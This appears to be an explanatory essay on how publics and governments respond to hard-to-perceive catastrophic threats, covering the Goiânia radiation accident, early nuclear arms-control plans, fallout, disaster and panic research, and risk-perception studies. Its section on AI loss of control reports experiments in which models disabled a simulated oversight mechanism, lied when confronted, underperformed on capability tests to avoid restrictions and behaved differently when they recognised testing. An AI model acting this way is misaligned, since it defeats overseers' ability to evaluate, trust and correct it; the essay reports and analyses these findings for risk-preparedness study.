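# How the public and governments respond to new and hard-to-perceive catastrophic threats

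## What makes a threat hard to perceive, and what counts as a response

A hard-to-perceive threat is a danger that people cannot notice directly and must learn of through instruments, experts or inference. Examples include radioactive fallout, a thinning ozone layer, a new virus in its first weeks, a terrorist plot and an AI system that has escaped human control. Almost everyone relies on someone else's report of these dangers, whereas people in a coastal town can see a storm approaching. The public reaction depends largely on whether people trust the report.

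Social scientists have studied how the public and governments react to new catastrophic threats since the early years of nuclear weapons. Psychologists have mostly asked how people judge an unfamiliar risk, while political scientists have asked why governments act on some warnings but not others. Their findings are now also used to predict how society would react to an AI catastrophe, since such predictions have to rely on evidence from older dangers. These predictions can easily go wrong when "perceive" and "respond" each have several meanings.

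### Four ways a danger escapes notice

The political scientist Christoph Meyer, who compared six cases of governments misjudging a threat, points out in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (2016) that nobody can have tested a theory against a truly novel danger, so forecasters cannot tell whether their theory applies. People tend to judge such a danger by the closest case they remember. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American central bankers remembered that they had coped when the dotcom share bubble burst in 2001, and they gave little attention to the bubble growing in mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay out from bundles of home loans.

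Other dangers are familiar to specialists, but people cannot sense them directly. In September 1987 two people in the Brazilian city of Goiânia took a metal assembly from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic, hoping to sell it for scrap. It held caesium-137, a strongly radioactive material used to treat cancer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reconstructed what followed in *Radiation sources* (1988). Nobody could feel the radiation. People could perceive only a blue glow in the dark, which attracted them. Friends and relatives came to look, several families took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some people rubbed the powder on their skin.

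People can also overlook a visible danger because it is still small and they misjudge its growth. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases in their country on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average answers formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. Cases were then doubling about every three days. At that rate, the count doubles five times in fifteen days and becomes 32 times as large. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes that cases will keep rising by the same number every three days expects the count to become only 6 times as large.

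Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth does not prevent the error. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* describes an experiment in which more than 80 per cent of the subjects estimating case numbers expected other people to guess too low, but the subjects then guessed too low themselves. Dangers that grow slowly are also hard to notice, because each year looks much like the last.

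An adversary can also hide the danger on purpose, as the planners of the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. Concealment differs from the other three features because an adversary who learns how others are trying to detect the danger can change the plan. Caesium, for example, gives off the same radiation whether or not anyone brings a detector.

### Four links between a danger and a working measure

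For a response to succeed, someone has to notice the danger, enough people have to believe it is real, someone with authority has to decide on a measure, and the measure has to work in time. Researchers divide this sequence differently. Meyer follows cases through collection, forecasting, prioritisation, mobilisation and implementation. The management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, whose article West summarises in *Best In Brief*, use recognition, prioritisation and mobilisation. Neither scheme makes belief a separate stage, but it seems to deserve one when people cannot check a danger for themselves, because whoever notices it must persuade them.

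In Goiânia, the authorities learned of the radiation a little over two weeks after the assembly left the clinic on 13 September. People fell ill, and four later died, but at first nobody connected the symptoms with radiation. Then one of the sick suspected the capsule and took its remnants to the city's public health department. On 28 September a physician recognised radiation sickness. The next day a local physicist measured high radiation levels, began evacuating two areas without waiting for orders, and alerted the authorities. Officials closed off the worst areas within a day. Over the next two months, a monitoring station in a stadium helped to screen some 112,000 people, of whom 249 were contaminated.

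Nearly all the delay in the Goiânia radiation accident came before anyone noticed the radiation. Officials then accepted the danger almost immediately, because a physicist had measured it with an instrument they trusted. Many hard-to-perceive threats have no such instrument, or have one whose readings experts dispute, and people can then take years to accept that the threat is real.

One broken link is enough to stop a response. If each of the four links held 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). This figure is only illustrative, because the links are not really independent. A convincing measurement, for example, also speeds up the decision. One common break is what Bazerman and Watkins call a "predictable surprise". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* gives their definition as a case in which at least some people know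 that a problem is getting worse and will probably end in a crisis, but the main decision-makers do not give it priority or act too slowly to prevent severe damage.

### Levels of response

People call very different things a response, and the differences matter because some of them cost almost nothing.

| Level | What it consists of | Where an observer can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | People worry about the danger | Polls |
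| Stated policy preference | People say they favour a measure | Polls |
| Law | Someone has a binding duty or a new power | Statutes, licences |
| Spending | Money and staff go to the problem | Budgets |
| Working capacity | Trained people, equipment and plans function on the day | Drills, audits, real emergencies |

Mobilisation means committing money, people, legal powers or collective effort, so it starts at the third row. Polls cover only the first two rows. Respondents can say they are worried and pick a policy from a list, but answering commits them to nothing and usually does not require them to give up anything else. They also cannot know whether an agency's emergency plan would work.

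In the coronavirus experiments, helping people perceive how fast cases were growing changed their stated preferences within minutes, but the studies did not measure whether anybody stayed at home as a result. Lammers and colleagues told one group that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were in fact doubling every three days. This group supported social distancing more than a group that had not read the message. In a further study, everyone received the doubling time, but some participants had to work out the count in three-day steps. Their estimates for two weeks ahead were 173 per cent higher than the others', and their support for distancing and a lockdown was again stronger.

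Gaps also occur higher up the table. The institute that owned the Goiânia clinic moved out around the end of 1985 and left the caesium machine behind. Its licence required it to tell the licensing authority, but it did not. Brazil had the rule but no working way to track the machine. *The Global School House on Rua 6* (Hansen, 2008) reports that the country began to require a licence that follows every source to its final disposal only after the accident.

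### Too little, too much, or aimed at the wrong thing

An under-response is action that is too late or too weak, given what people knew and could have done at the time. An over-response imposes burdens that the danger did not justify or that a lighter measure would have avoided. Meyer traces both to the same few errors of judgement. Governments can misjudge how probable or severe a threat is, get the scale or scope of the measure wrong, or act too early or too late.

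The closure of European airspace in April 2010 is a clear example of over-response. After the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted, aviation authorities followed existing guidance that aircraft should avoid volcanic ash at any concentration. Daily flights fell by more than 80 per cent within three days. The ban disrupted travel for 10 million passengers and cost the industry over 1.7 billion dollars before the authorities began to base flight restrictions on ash density, five days after the eruption.

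A response can also be misdirected. It may be large enough but target the wrong danger, or use a tool that cannot address the right one. The previous crash had given central bankers confidence in national monetary policy, but that policy could not deal with the repercussions of the 2008 crash. Meyer found that officials in all six cases had applied a vivid lesson from an earlier episode to a threat that only looked similar.

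Governments under-respond for different reasons. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity* (2021), a study of vaccination policy in Italy, borrows a scheme for classifying inaction from Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart. Inaction can be ideological, when officials think the state should not be involved, or imposed, when institutions are deadlocked. It can also be reluctant, when governments lack tools and resources, or inadvertent, when officials under stress do not see what is important. More public alarm might reduce inadvertent inaction, but it would do little for a government that lacks the tools to act.

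Authorities can notice a threat too late and then overreact to it. At Goiânia, they were late to notice the radioactive contamination, and then, under strong political and public pressure, set clean-up limits well below those a cost-benefit analysis would have produced. Those limits are the main reason the clean-up left 3,500 cubic metres of waste.

Whether a response was excessive is partly a matter of opinion. *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, an article on governments that overreact deliberately, treats overreaction as both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation, and notes that leaders may choose it to please the public. Daugbjerg and McConnell (2021), in *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, object that talk of disproportionate policy pays too little attention to politics. They have a point, since a measure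 that does little against the danger may still help the government's standing a good deal. But this explains only why leaders choose such measures. A reader who wants to know whether a society would survive a given threat still has to ask what the measures cost and how well they work.

### Why the record is hard to read

A disaster that people prevented looks much like a false alarm afterwards. The economist Alex Tabarrok argues in *The Prophet's Paradox* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. His example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut the use of ozone-depleting chemicals, which people don't credit for the skin cancers they never got. It is similarly hard to tell whether the year 2000 computer problem was a false alarm, because it passed quietly after years of repairs.

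To tell the two apart, an analyst needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the measure. *Incomplete assessments*, an article on COVID-19 policy, calls for estimates of both the harm a measure caused and the harm it averted. Analysts can sometimes base a counterfactual on a known physical mechanism or a comparison with places that did not act. Often neither is available, and people accept whichever explanation suits them.

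The commonly cited cases are also a poor sample. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, acknowledge that most cases in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reports are ones where a warning existed and nobody acted on it. Such a collection shows how often a warning preceded a disaster, but an official assessing a new warning needs to know how often a disaster follows a warning, which requires counting all the warnings that no disaster followed. Meyer chose cases partly for their prominence in the news and concedes that forgotten fiascos may well exist.

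False alarms are also hard to count. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, gathered 88 claims that regulators had acted against a trivial or non-existent risk, and had to devise categories for the claims that were themselves mistaken. Hindsight distorts counts of missed warnings too. Meyer notes that many of the often-cited early warnings of the Rwandan genocide prove, on closer examination, to have lacked specificity or credibility.

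### Loss of control and AI takeover

In 1988 the IAEA used the phrase "loss of control" for radioactive sources that had gone astray, as at Goiânia. A stray source does not resist recovery. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, uses the phrase for something worse, which it defines as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The AI incidents of 2026 did not meet that definition.

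Other definitions of loss of control differ in scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires no clear path to regaining control, which arguably excludes an emergency that a government could end by switching off a country's data centres. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is much broader and covers any risk from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A survey about "loss of control" could therefore cover quite different events, depending on which definition the pollster used.

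Loss of control can be active, when an AI system works to undermine the people in charge of it, or passive, when people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. AI takeover is a narrower idea, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. It belongs among the cases that *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) classes as impossible to reverse, which need not end in extinction but could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. An attempted takeover that people defeat only after enormous harm would count as loss of control but not as takeover. Gradual dependence is harder to classify because it is unclear when something that people accepted step by step becomes something done against their will.

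Loss of control over AI can be hard to perceive in all four ways. No AI takeover has happened, so forecasts cannot be checked against past cases. The decisive events would be computations inside data centres, which people learn about through logs and tests. AI capabilities have grown exponentially by at least one measure. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the length of the tasks that AI agents can carry out on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, more than tripling each year. Passive loss of control, by contrast, might happen so gradually that no single step alarms anyone.

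Models can also conceal their actions and abilities. In laboratory experiments described in the same review, models told to reach a goal at all costs disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements when confronted. Others scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that a high score would restrict their use. Models also regularly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem the physicist at Goiânia did not have when measuring radiation from the caesium.

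This makes every stage of the response harder. People rely on tests to notice the danger, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. The public and officials then have to decide whether to believe in the danger while experts disagree about whether it is plausible. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Timing may be the hardest part, since some kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than people can decide what to do. For the most serious incidents, Gruetzemacher's plan includes shutting down power supplies despite catastrophic collateral damage. An official seems unlikely to give that order based on a warning that some of the relevant experts consider implausible.

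## Nuclear weapons, fallout and the first disaster studies, 1945–1963

Scientists working on the atomic bomb warned of a nuclear arms race before the weapon was first tested. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. He proposed that the United States tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin negotiating international control. In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, sent the government a fuller warning. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that an arms race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the weapon, and that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

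Franck and colleagues made a good forecast of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. It tested its first in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, usually predicted that it would take twenty years, as Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The two forecasts differed partly over uranium. Groves believed that the United States and its allies could buy up most of the world's supply, but he treated this effort as a state secret, so few people could challenge his estimate. Franck and colleagues had already considered and rejected this idea, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and was unlikely to lack uranium.

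The Chicago scientists also asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of other nations. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that any later agreement needed. The committee advising President Truman met on 21 June and, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

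### Three plans for control

After Hiroshima, people no longer had to rely on physicists' claims that one bomb could destroy a city. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a widespread belief in late 1945 and 1946 that any future major war would wipe out cities and kill millions. Governments took up proposals that would normally have looked naive. The most detailed was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report after the two officials who led the work.

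The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the report's other consultants did not think inspections would be enough if countries kept their own uranium mines and plants. They wanted a United Nations authority to own the mines and carry out all the dangerous work. This would make cheating easier to spot, because any uranium plant not run by the authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for. The authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the arrangement collapsed.

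Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the proposed international atomic authority but added that violators would be punished swiftly and that no country could veto the punishment. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a different plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
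|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | A UN authority owns uranium mines and runs all dangerous plants | An authority runs dangerous plants and licenses or inspects the rest | A treaty bans making, holding and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The US hands them over in stages once the authority exists | The US gives them up once controls are working | The US destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
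| Violations | The report sets no penalties | Punishment is swift and nobody can veto it | Each country applies its own law, and the veto stays |

In December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was never adopted because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

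### Why both powers kept building

Each side's plan required the other side to give up its main protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to a survey of its uranium while the United States still had its bombs, and the Americans could withdraw partway through with little loss. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its bombs before anyone had checked whether the Soviet Union was making its own. Even a government that sincerely wanted disarmament would have had good reason to refuse the other side's offer.

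There is also considerable evidence that neither government was sincere. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's files to show how Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, revised their position at the United Nations in late 1946. When the Americans complained that the Soviet proposals did not mention inspection, Molotov suggested adding it and Stalin agreed. Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Such a late recollection is weak evidence by itself, but the crash programme supports it.

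American leaders had their own reasons to be wary of international control. Their army was demobilising quickly while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes a government unwilling to surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls. Zaidi and Dafoe write that some powerful American supporters of control wanted mainly to be seen negotiating, because the policy was popular, and expected to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Baruch's team preferred no deal to a weaker one because they thought the United States would dominate atomic weapons for decades. Groves's estimate that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb made that choice look safer than it was.

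Both governments could therefore say they wanted disarmament while giving up very little, and saying so improved their standing with audiences who could not easily compare the offers. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946), a telegram sent a week after Baruch's speech, reported that Soviet newspapers had quoted Gromyko's proposal at length but had not yet described the contents of Baruch's.

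### Does the nuclear record show that governments can act in time?

The years before 1963 give little support to the common argument that nuclear weapons are an encouraging precedent for international control of AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), for example, credits the global community with preventing the use and spread of the world's deadliest weapons. But the United States had used the bomb twice before any government proposed a control plan at the United Nations. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Zaidi and Dafoe put the combined American and Soviet arsenals at fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

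Governments noticed this danger early and believed it was real, which are often the hardest steps in responding to a hard-to-perceive threat. They also mobilised on an enormous scale, but put most of the money and people into building weapons. They failed to agree on joint controls. Better warnings would probably not have helped much, because the fear that made control attractive also made each government want its own bomb.

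No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today only nine do. Treaties probably helped. It is much harder to tell how safe the world has been, because even if the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the world would have had about a 45 per cent chance of getting through eighty years without one (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Rendall (2022) argues that deterrence cannot last indefinitely, and that governments tolerate the risk because they enjoy most of the benefits of nuclear weapons while future generations bear much of the expected harm.

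### How fallout became a public issue

The early debate was mostly about blast. Far fewer people worried about fallout, the radioactive dust that a nuclear explosion throws into the air, until the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because a form of lithium that they had thought would stay largely inert added to the reaction.

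Fallout fell on inhabited islands in the Marshall Islands, and the American authorities took two to three days to evacuate them. It also fell as white ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The boat had been outside the zone that the United States had closed to shipping, but Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said it must have been well inside. Japanese scientists analysed the ash themselves, inspectors found radioactive tuna in the fish markets, and more than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

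Most people were never near a test, and for them the danger was harder to notice. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, falls with rain onto pasture. Cows eat the grass, children drink the milk, and the strontium settles in their growing bones and teeth because it behaves chemically like calcium. Half of it decays in about 29 years. Nobody can see or taste it, and any cancer it causes looks the same as cancer from other causes.

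In December 1958, scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. Much of a baby tooth forms before birth and in the first year of life, so a tooth that falls out at age six or seven still contains strontium that the child absorbed as an infant. The physician Louise Reiss published the first results in the journal *Science* in November 1961. Among children born in the early 1950s, those born later had more strontium-90 in their teeth.

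The survey measured exposure and could not show that any child had become ill. It was also seriously limited as a warning system, because teeth revealed exposure only years after it had happened. Scientists disagreed throughout the period about how much harm such small doses did, and defenders of testing pointed out that people receive more radiation from natural sources. But parents no longer had to rely on the government to know that fallout was reaching their children, because they had supplied the evidence from their own city themselves.

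Opposition to testing grew as measurements of fallout accumulated. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks. On 1 November 1961 women in dozens of American cities left their homes and jobs for a day to protest, many citing contaminated milk.

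### The Cuban missile crisis and the test ban

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and after nearly two weeks the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. American officials did not know at the time that the Soviet forces in Cuba already had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, which those forces might have used against an invasion.

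The Cuban missile crisis was a warning shot, an event short of catastrophe that draws attention to a larger future danger. The Option Space, a newsletter that examined whether such events lead to international agreements, describes the first responses as narrow agreements between the two superpowers. They set up a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in June 1963 and agreed to a limited test ban that August. These became a basis for wider agreements, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

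The Cuban missile crisis probably explains the timing of the test ban better than its contents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. The Soviet government would accept only a few visits a year. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by leaving underground tests legal and banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance.

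Those tests also spread most of the fallout, so it is difficult to say how much the protests shaped the treaty. A government that cared only about verification might have chosen the same terms. But Kennedy thought the health argument would persuade people. In his televised address about the treaty in July 1963, he talked about children with bone cancer and leukaemia and said even one such child should concern everyone.

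The treaty succeeded in reducing fallout. Strontium-90 levels in milk fell after the mid-1960s, even though France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did much less to reduce the threat of nuclear war. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground, and the American arsenal kept growing until 1967. The public had won a ban on the tests that contaminated their food, but the ban did not require either government to give up any weapons.

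### Studying disasters to prepare for nuclear war

Military planners also wanted to know how civilians would behave in a nuclear attack. They could not observe one, so they paid social scientists to study peacetime disasters. Stehrenberger (2014) traces the world's first disaster research group to 1949, when the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) in Chicago created it at the prompting of a branch of the US Army. By 1954 the group had interviewed more than 1,000 people caught up in 70 disasters. The National Research Council set up a Committee on Disaster Studies after the chief medical officers of the army, navy and air force asked for one.

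The researchers tried to reach disaster sites quickly and ask survivors to recount what had happened step by step. Atomic Skies (2014), a history blog, describes their work around Judsonia, Arkansas, after a tornado in 1952. Working twelve-hour days for two weeks, they interviewed 423 people for an average of an hour and a half each. They asked when people had realised the tornado was coming, whether they had heeded the warning signs, and whether they had panicked, wept or prayed. Back in Chicago, the team coded the answers onto punch cards for analysis.

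### How rare is panic?

The army had worried that civilians would panic, but researchers found very little panic. After the attacks of September 2001, the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed five decades of this work in *Panic* (2002). He reports that people in disasters are often terrified but rarely lose control, and that they usually help those next to them. The American government's survey of wartime bombing had found little chaos even in German and Japanese cities under attack. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the main American centre for disaster research, told Clarke that in nearly 700 field studies he could cite only a very few marginal cases of panic.

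One of Clarke's cases is a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in the main room when staff told them to leave. Most queued calmly at two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or climbed over tables once smoke and flames came in, but few seemed willing to sacrifice others to save themselves. Clarke concludes that more people would have survived if they had felt urgency sooner.

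Clarke mentions exceptions, including uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm and occasional stampedes at football grounds, and concedes that nobody has surveyed enough disasters to prove statistically that panic is rare. The finding also depends on how panic is defined. Smithsonian Magazine's *Great Los Angeles Air Raid Terrified Citizens* describes 38 minutes of "chaos and panic" after Hawaii's authorities sent out a false missile alert in January 2018, with people leaving their cars on the highway to find shelter. Clarke would probably call this fear rather than panic, since looking for shelter is a sensible response to a missile. But if researchers count every purposeful escape as sensible, they will find very little panic in any disaster.

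How far the finding extends is also uncertain. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, which makes a similar case against the panic myth, draws mainly on American field studies and urges caution about applying them to other countries. Most of the disasters studied were fires, floods and storms, which people could see, and invisible contamination might produce a different reaction. Nearly everyone screened after the Goiânia accident was uncontaminated, so large numbers of worried people asking for tests may be a more realistic problem than a stampede.

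### Disbelief and delay

On the night of 22 September 1959, the Chicago White Sox won their baseball league, and the city's fire commissioner celebrated by sounding the air-raid sirens for five minutes. The signal officially meant that an attack might be about half an hour away, and few people knew beforehand that the sirens would sound. For *Joy in Mudville*, Katz, Kessin and colleagues (1960) interviewed 241 heads of household about what they had thought and done.

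About 28 per cent of those who heard the sirens knew at once that they were for the baseball. But half of the household heads thought, at least briefly, that the warning might be real, and about a quarter of that half felt certain that it was. Most of those who thought a raid was possible were frightened, but very few people did anything to protect themselves. Some were not sure enough, some were waiting for a second signal to confirm the first, and others thought that nothing would help or did not know what to do.

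Many people looked for confirmation. They typically asked someone at home or looked out of the window, then turned on the radio, then went outside. Looking outside can show whether a tornado is coming, but not whether bombers are half an hour away. The official instructions were to tune to one of two emergency radio frequencies and stay off the telephone. Only 27 per cent knew where to find the emergency station on the dial, and a tenth of those who thought the raid might be real telephoned to find out more.

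The baseball victory gave Chicagoans an unusually easy reason to dismiss the sirens, and the interviews took place five to thirteen weeks later, when some memories had faded. But most people in Oakland, California, had also assumed a test or a mistake when sirens sounded there by accident one morning in 1955, although there was no victory to explain them. Chicagoans took the warning more seriously than people in Oakland did.

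In *The Occasion Instant*, Mack and Baker (1961) looked for patterns across several such false alarms. People who thought war was likely tended to take the sirens seriously, although hardly any of them could know what was then happening abroad. People with a college education were more likely to dismiss the warning than those who had only finished high school. Mack and Baker suggested that people of high status are less willing to believe in a disaster that would ruin everything they have. This is speculative, and college graduates may have known more about false alarms. If Mack and Baker are right, the officials who have to act on a warning may be among the slowest to believe it.

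### Elite panic

Officials often withhold bad news because they expect the public to panic. Participants in later exercises on AI emergencies, run by the American research organisation RAND, voiced the same fear. If disbelief is more common than panic, such secrecy makes matters worse, because people looking for confirmation find none.

Clarke and Chess (2008), in *Elites and Panic*, proposed that researchers study the people in charge as well as the crowd. They distinguished elites who fear panic, elites who cause it and elites who panic themselves, and drew examples from their research on the 2001 anthrax attacks. In an interview that Schneier quotes in *Elite Panic*, the writer Rebecca Solnit credits them with coining the term "elite panic".

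Clarke described how false reassurance can damage trust. The US Army promised people living near its chemical weapons stockpiles that no chemicals could escape while the weapons were being destroyed. Some mustard gas and sarin escaped, and the army then said there had been no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the army's promises, so they might also ignore it in a real emergency. Strauss's claim about the *Lucky Dragon* was also meant to reassure people, but it failed because Japanese scientists could test the ash.

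The evidence for elite panic is much weaker than the evidence that crowds rarely panic. Clarke and Chess call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and they rely on chosen examples rather than a count of how often officials overreact. Officials may also keep secrets for reasons other than fear of panic. Groves kept his uranium purchases secret to preserve an American advantage, and officials who play down an accident may want to avoid blame.

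## How people judge unfamiliar dangers: research and Three Mile Island, 1969–1988

Disaster researchers in the 1950s mostly studied how people behave in emergencies. In the late 1960s, engineers and psychologists began to ask how people judge dangers in ordinary times, because the public seemed to fear some technologies far more than their death tolls warranted. Many Americans objected to nuclear power stations, for example, but accepted cars, which killed more than 50,000 of them a year.

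Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to explain this in 1969. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so past statistics would show which risks people accept. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, summarise his two main conclusions. The risk people accept rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they will accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. For the same benefit, they will accept about 1,000 times as much risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, as from something imposed on them, such as food preservatives.

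Starr was assuming a great deal. Accident statistics cannot show whether people accept a risk or do not know about it, and someone who lives downwind of a factory may have no affordable way to avoid the smoke. Slovic and other psychologists in Oregon therefore decided to ask people directly.

### Judging danger by what comes to mind

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this the availability heuristic in 1973. It usually works, because common events are easier to remember, but it misleads people when rare events are vivid or get heavy news coverage.

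In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Slovic and their colleagues published a study in which they asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma.

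Mistaken death counts do not explain the fear of nuclear power, however. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reported that League members and students had ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members and students also thought it killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list.

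For a disastrous year, however, almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. A government study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. The 3,300 figure excluded later cancer deaths, so the gap between the public and the experts was somewhat smaller than it looks. The availability heuristic may still have contributed to the high public estimates, since anyone who had seen pictures of Hiroshima could easily imagine a nuclear disaster.

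### How the psychometric studies worked

Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic and their colleagues set out their method in *How safe is safe enough?* (1978). They gave 76 people, League members in Oregon and their husbands, a list of 30 hazards that included nuclear power, pesticides, handguns, skiing and vaccinations. Some participants ranked the list by benefit to society and others by the risk of dying. Each participant gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then said how much safer each hazard would have to become for them to find it acceptable.

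Finally, everyone rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The scales covered whether people face the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well the people exposed and scientists understand it, whether people can control it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much dread it provokes and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The researchers averaged the answers, so each hazard had nine average scores.

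Many of those numbers rise and fall together. For example, hazards that seem voluntary to people usually also seem controllable and well understood. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between hazards as possible. The weights, or loadings, run from -1 to 1 and show how strongly each scale correlates with each sum. In 1978, two sums captured about 80 per cent of the variation.

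Researchers now usually call these two dimensions "unknown risk" and "dread risk". People place a danger high on unknown risk if they think it is new, unobservable, slow to take effect and poorly understood. They place it high on dread risk if it feels uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. Psychologists later applied the idea of dread risk to terrorist attacks. In the 1978 results, however, dread itself loaded slightly more on the first dimension (0.67) than on the second (0.60). The current grouping emerged from later studies with more hazards and more scales.

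Dread mattered most for policy. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was, and the more they wanted its risk reduced and strict government regulation. Slovic repeated this finding in the journal *Science* in 1987. Experts' judgements of risk closely followed annual deaths and had little to do with either dimension. Experts and the public could therefore agree on a technology's death toll and still disagree about its risk.

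### Placing nuclear power and X-rays on the map

Researchers can map every hazard using the two dimensions as axes. Nuclear power and medical X-rays are useful to compare because both expose people to radiation. The ratings below come from *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016), which repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans in 2013. A higher number means people thought the description fitted better.

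| Description | Nuclear power | X-rays | Average of 30 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.86 | 2.85 |
| Delayed in its effects | 4.39 | 5.74 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.99 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.40 |
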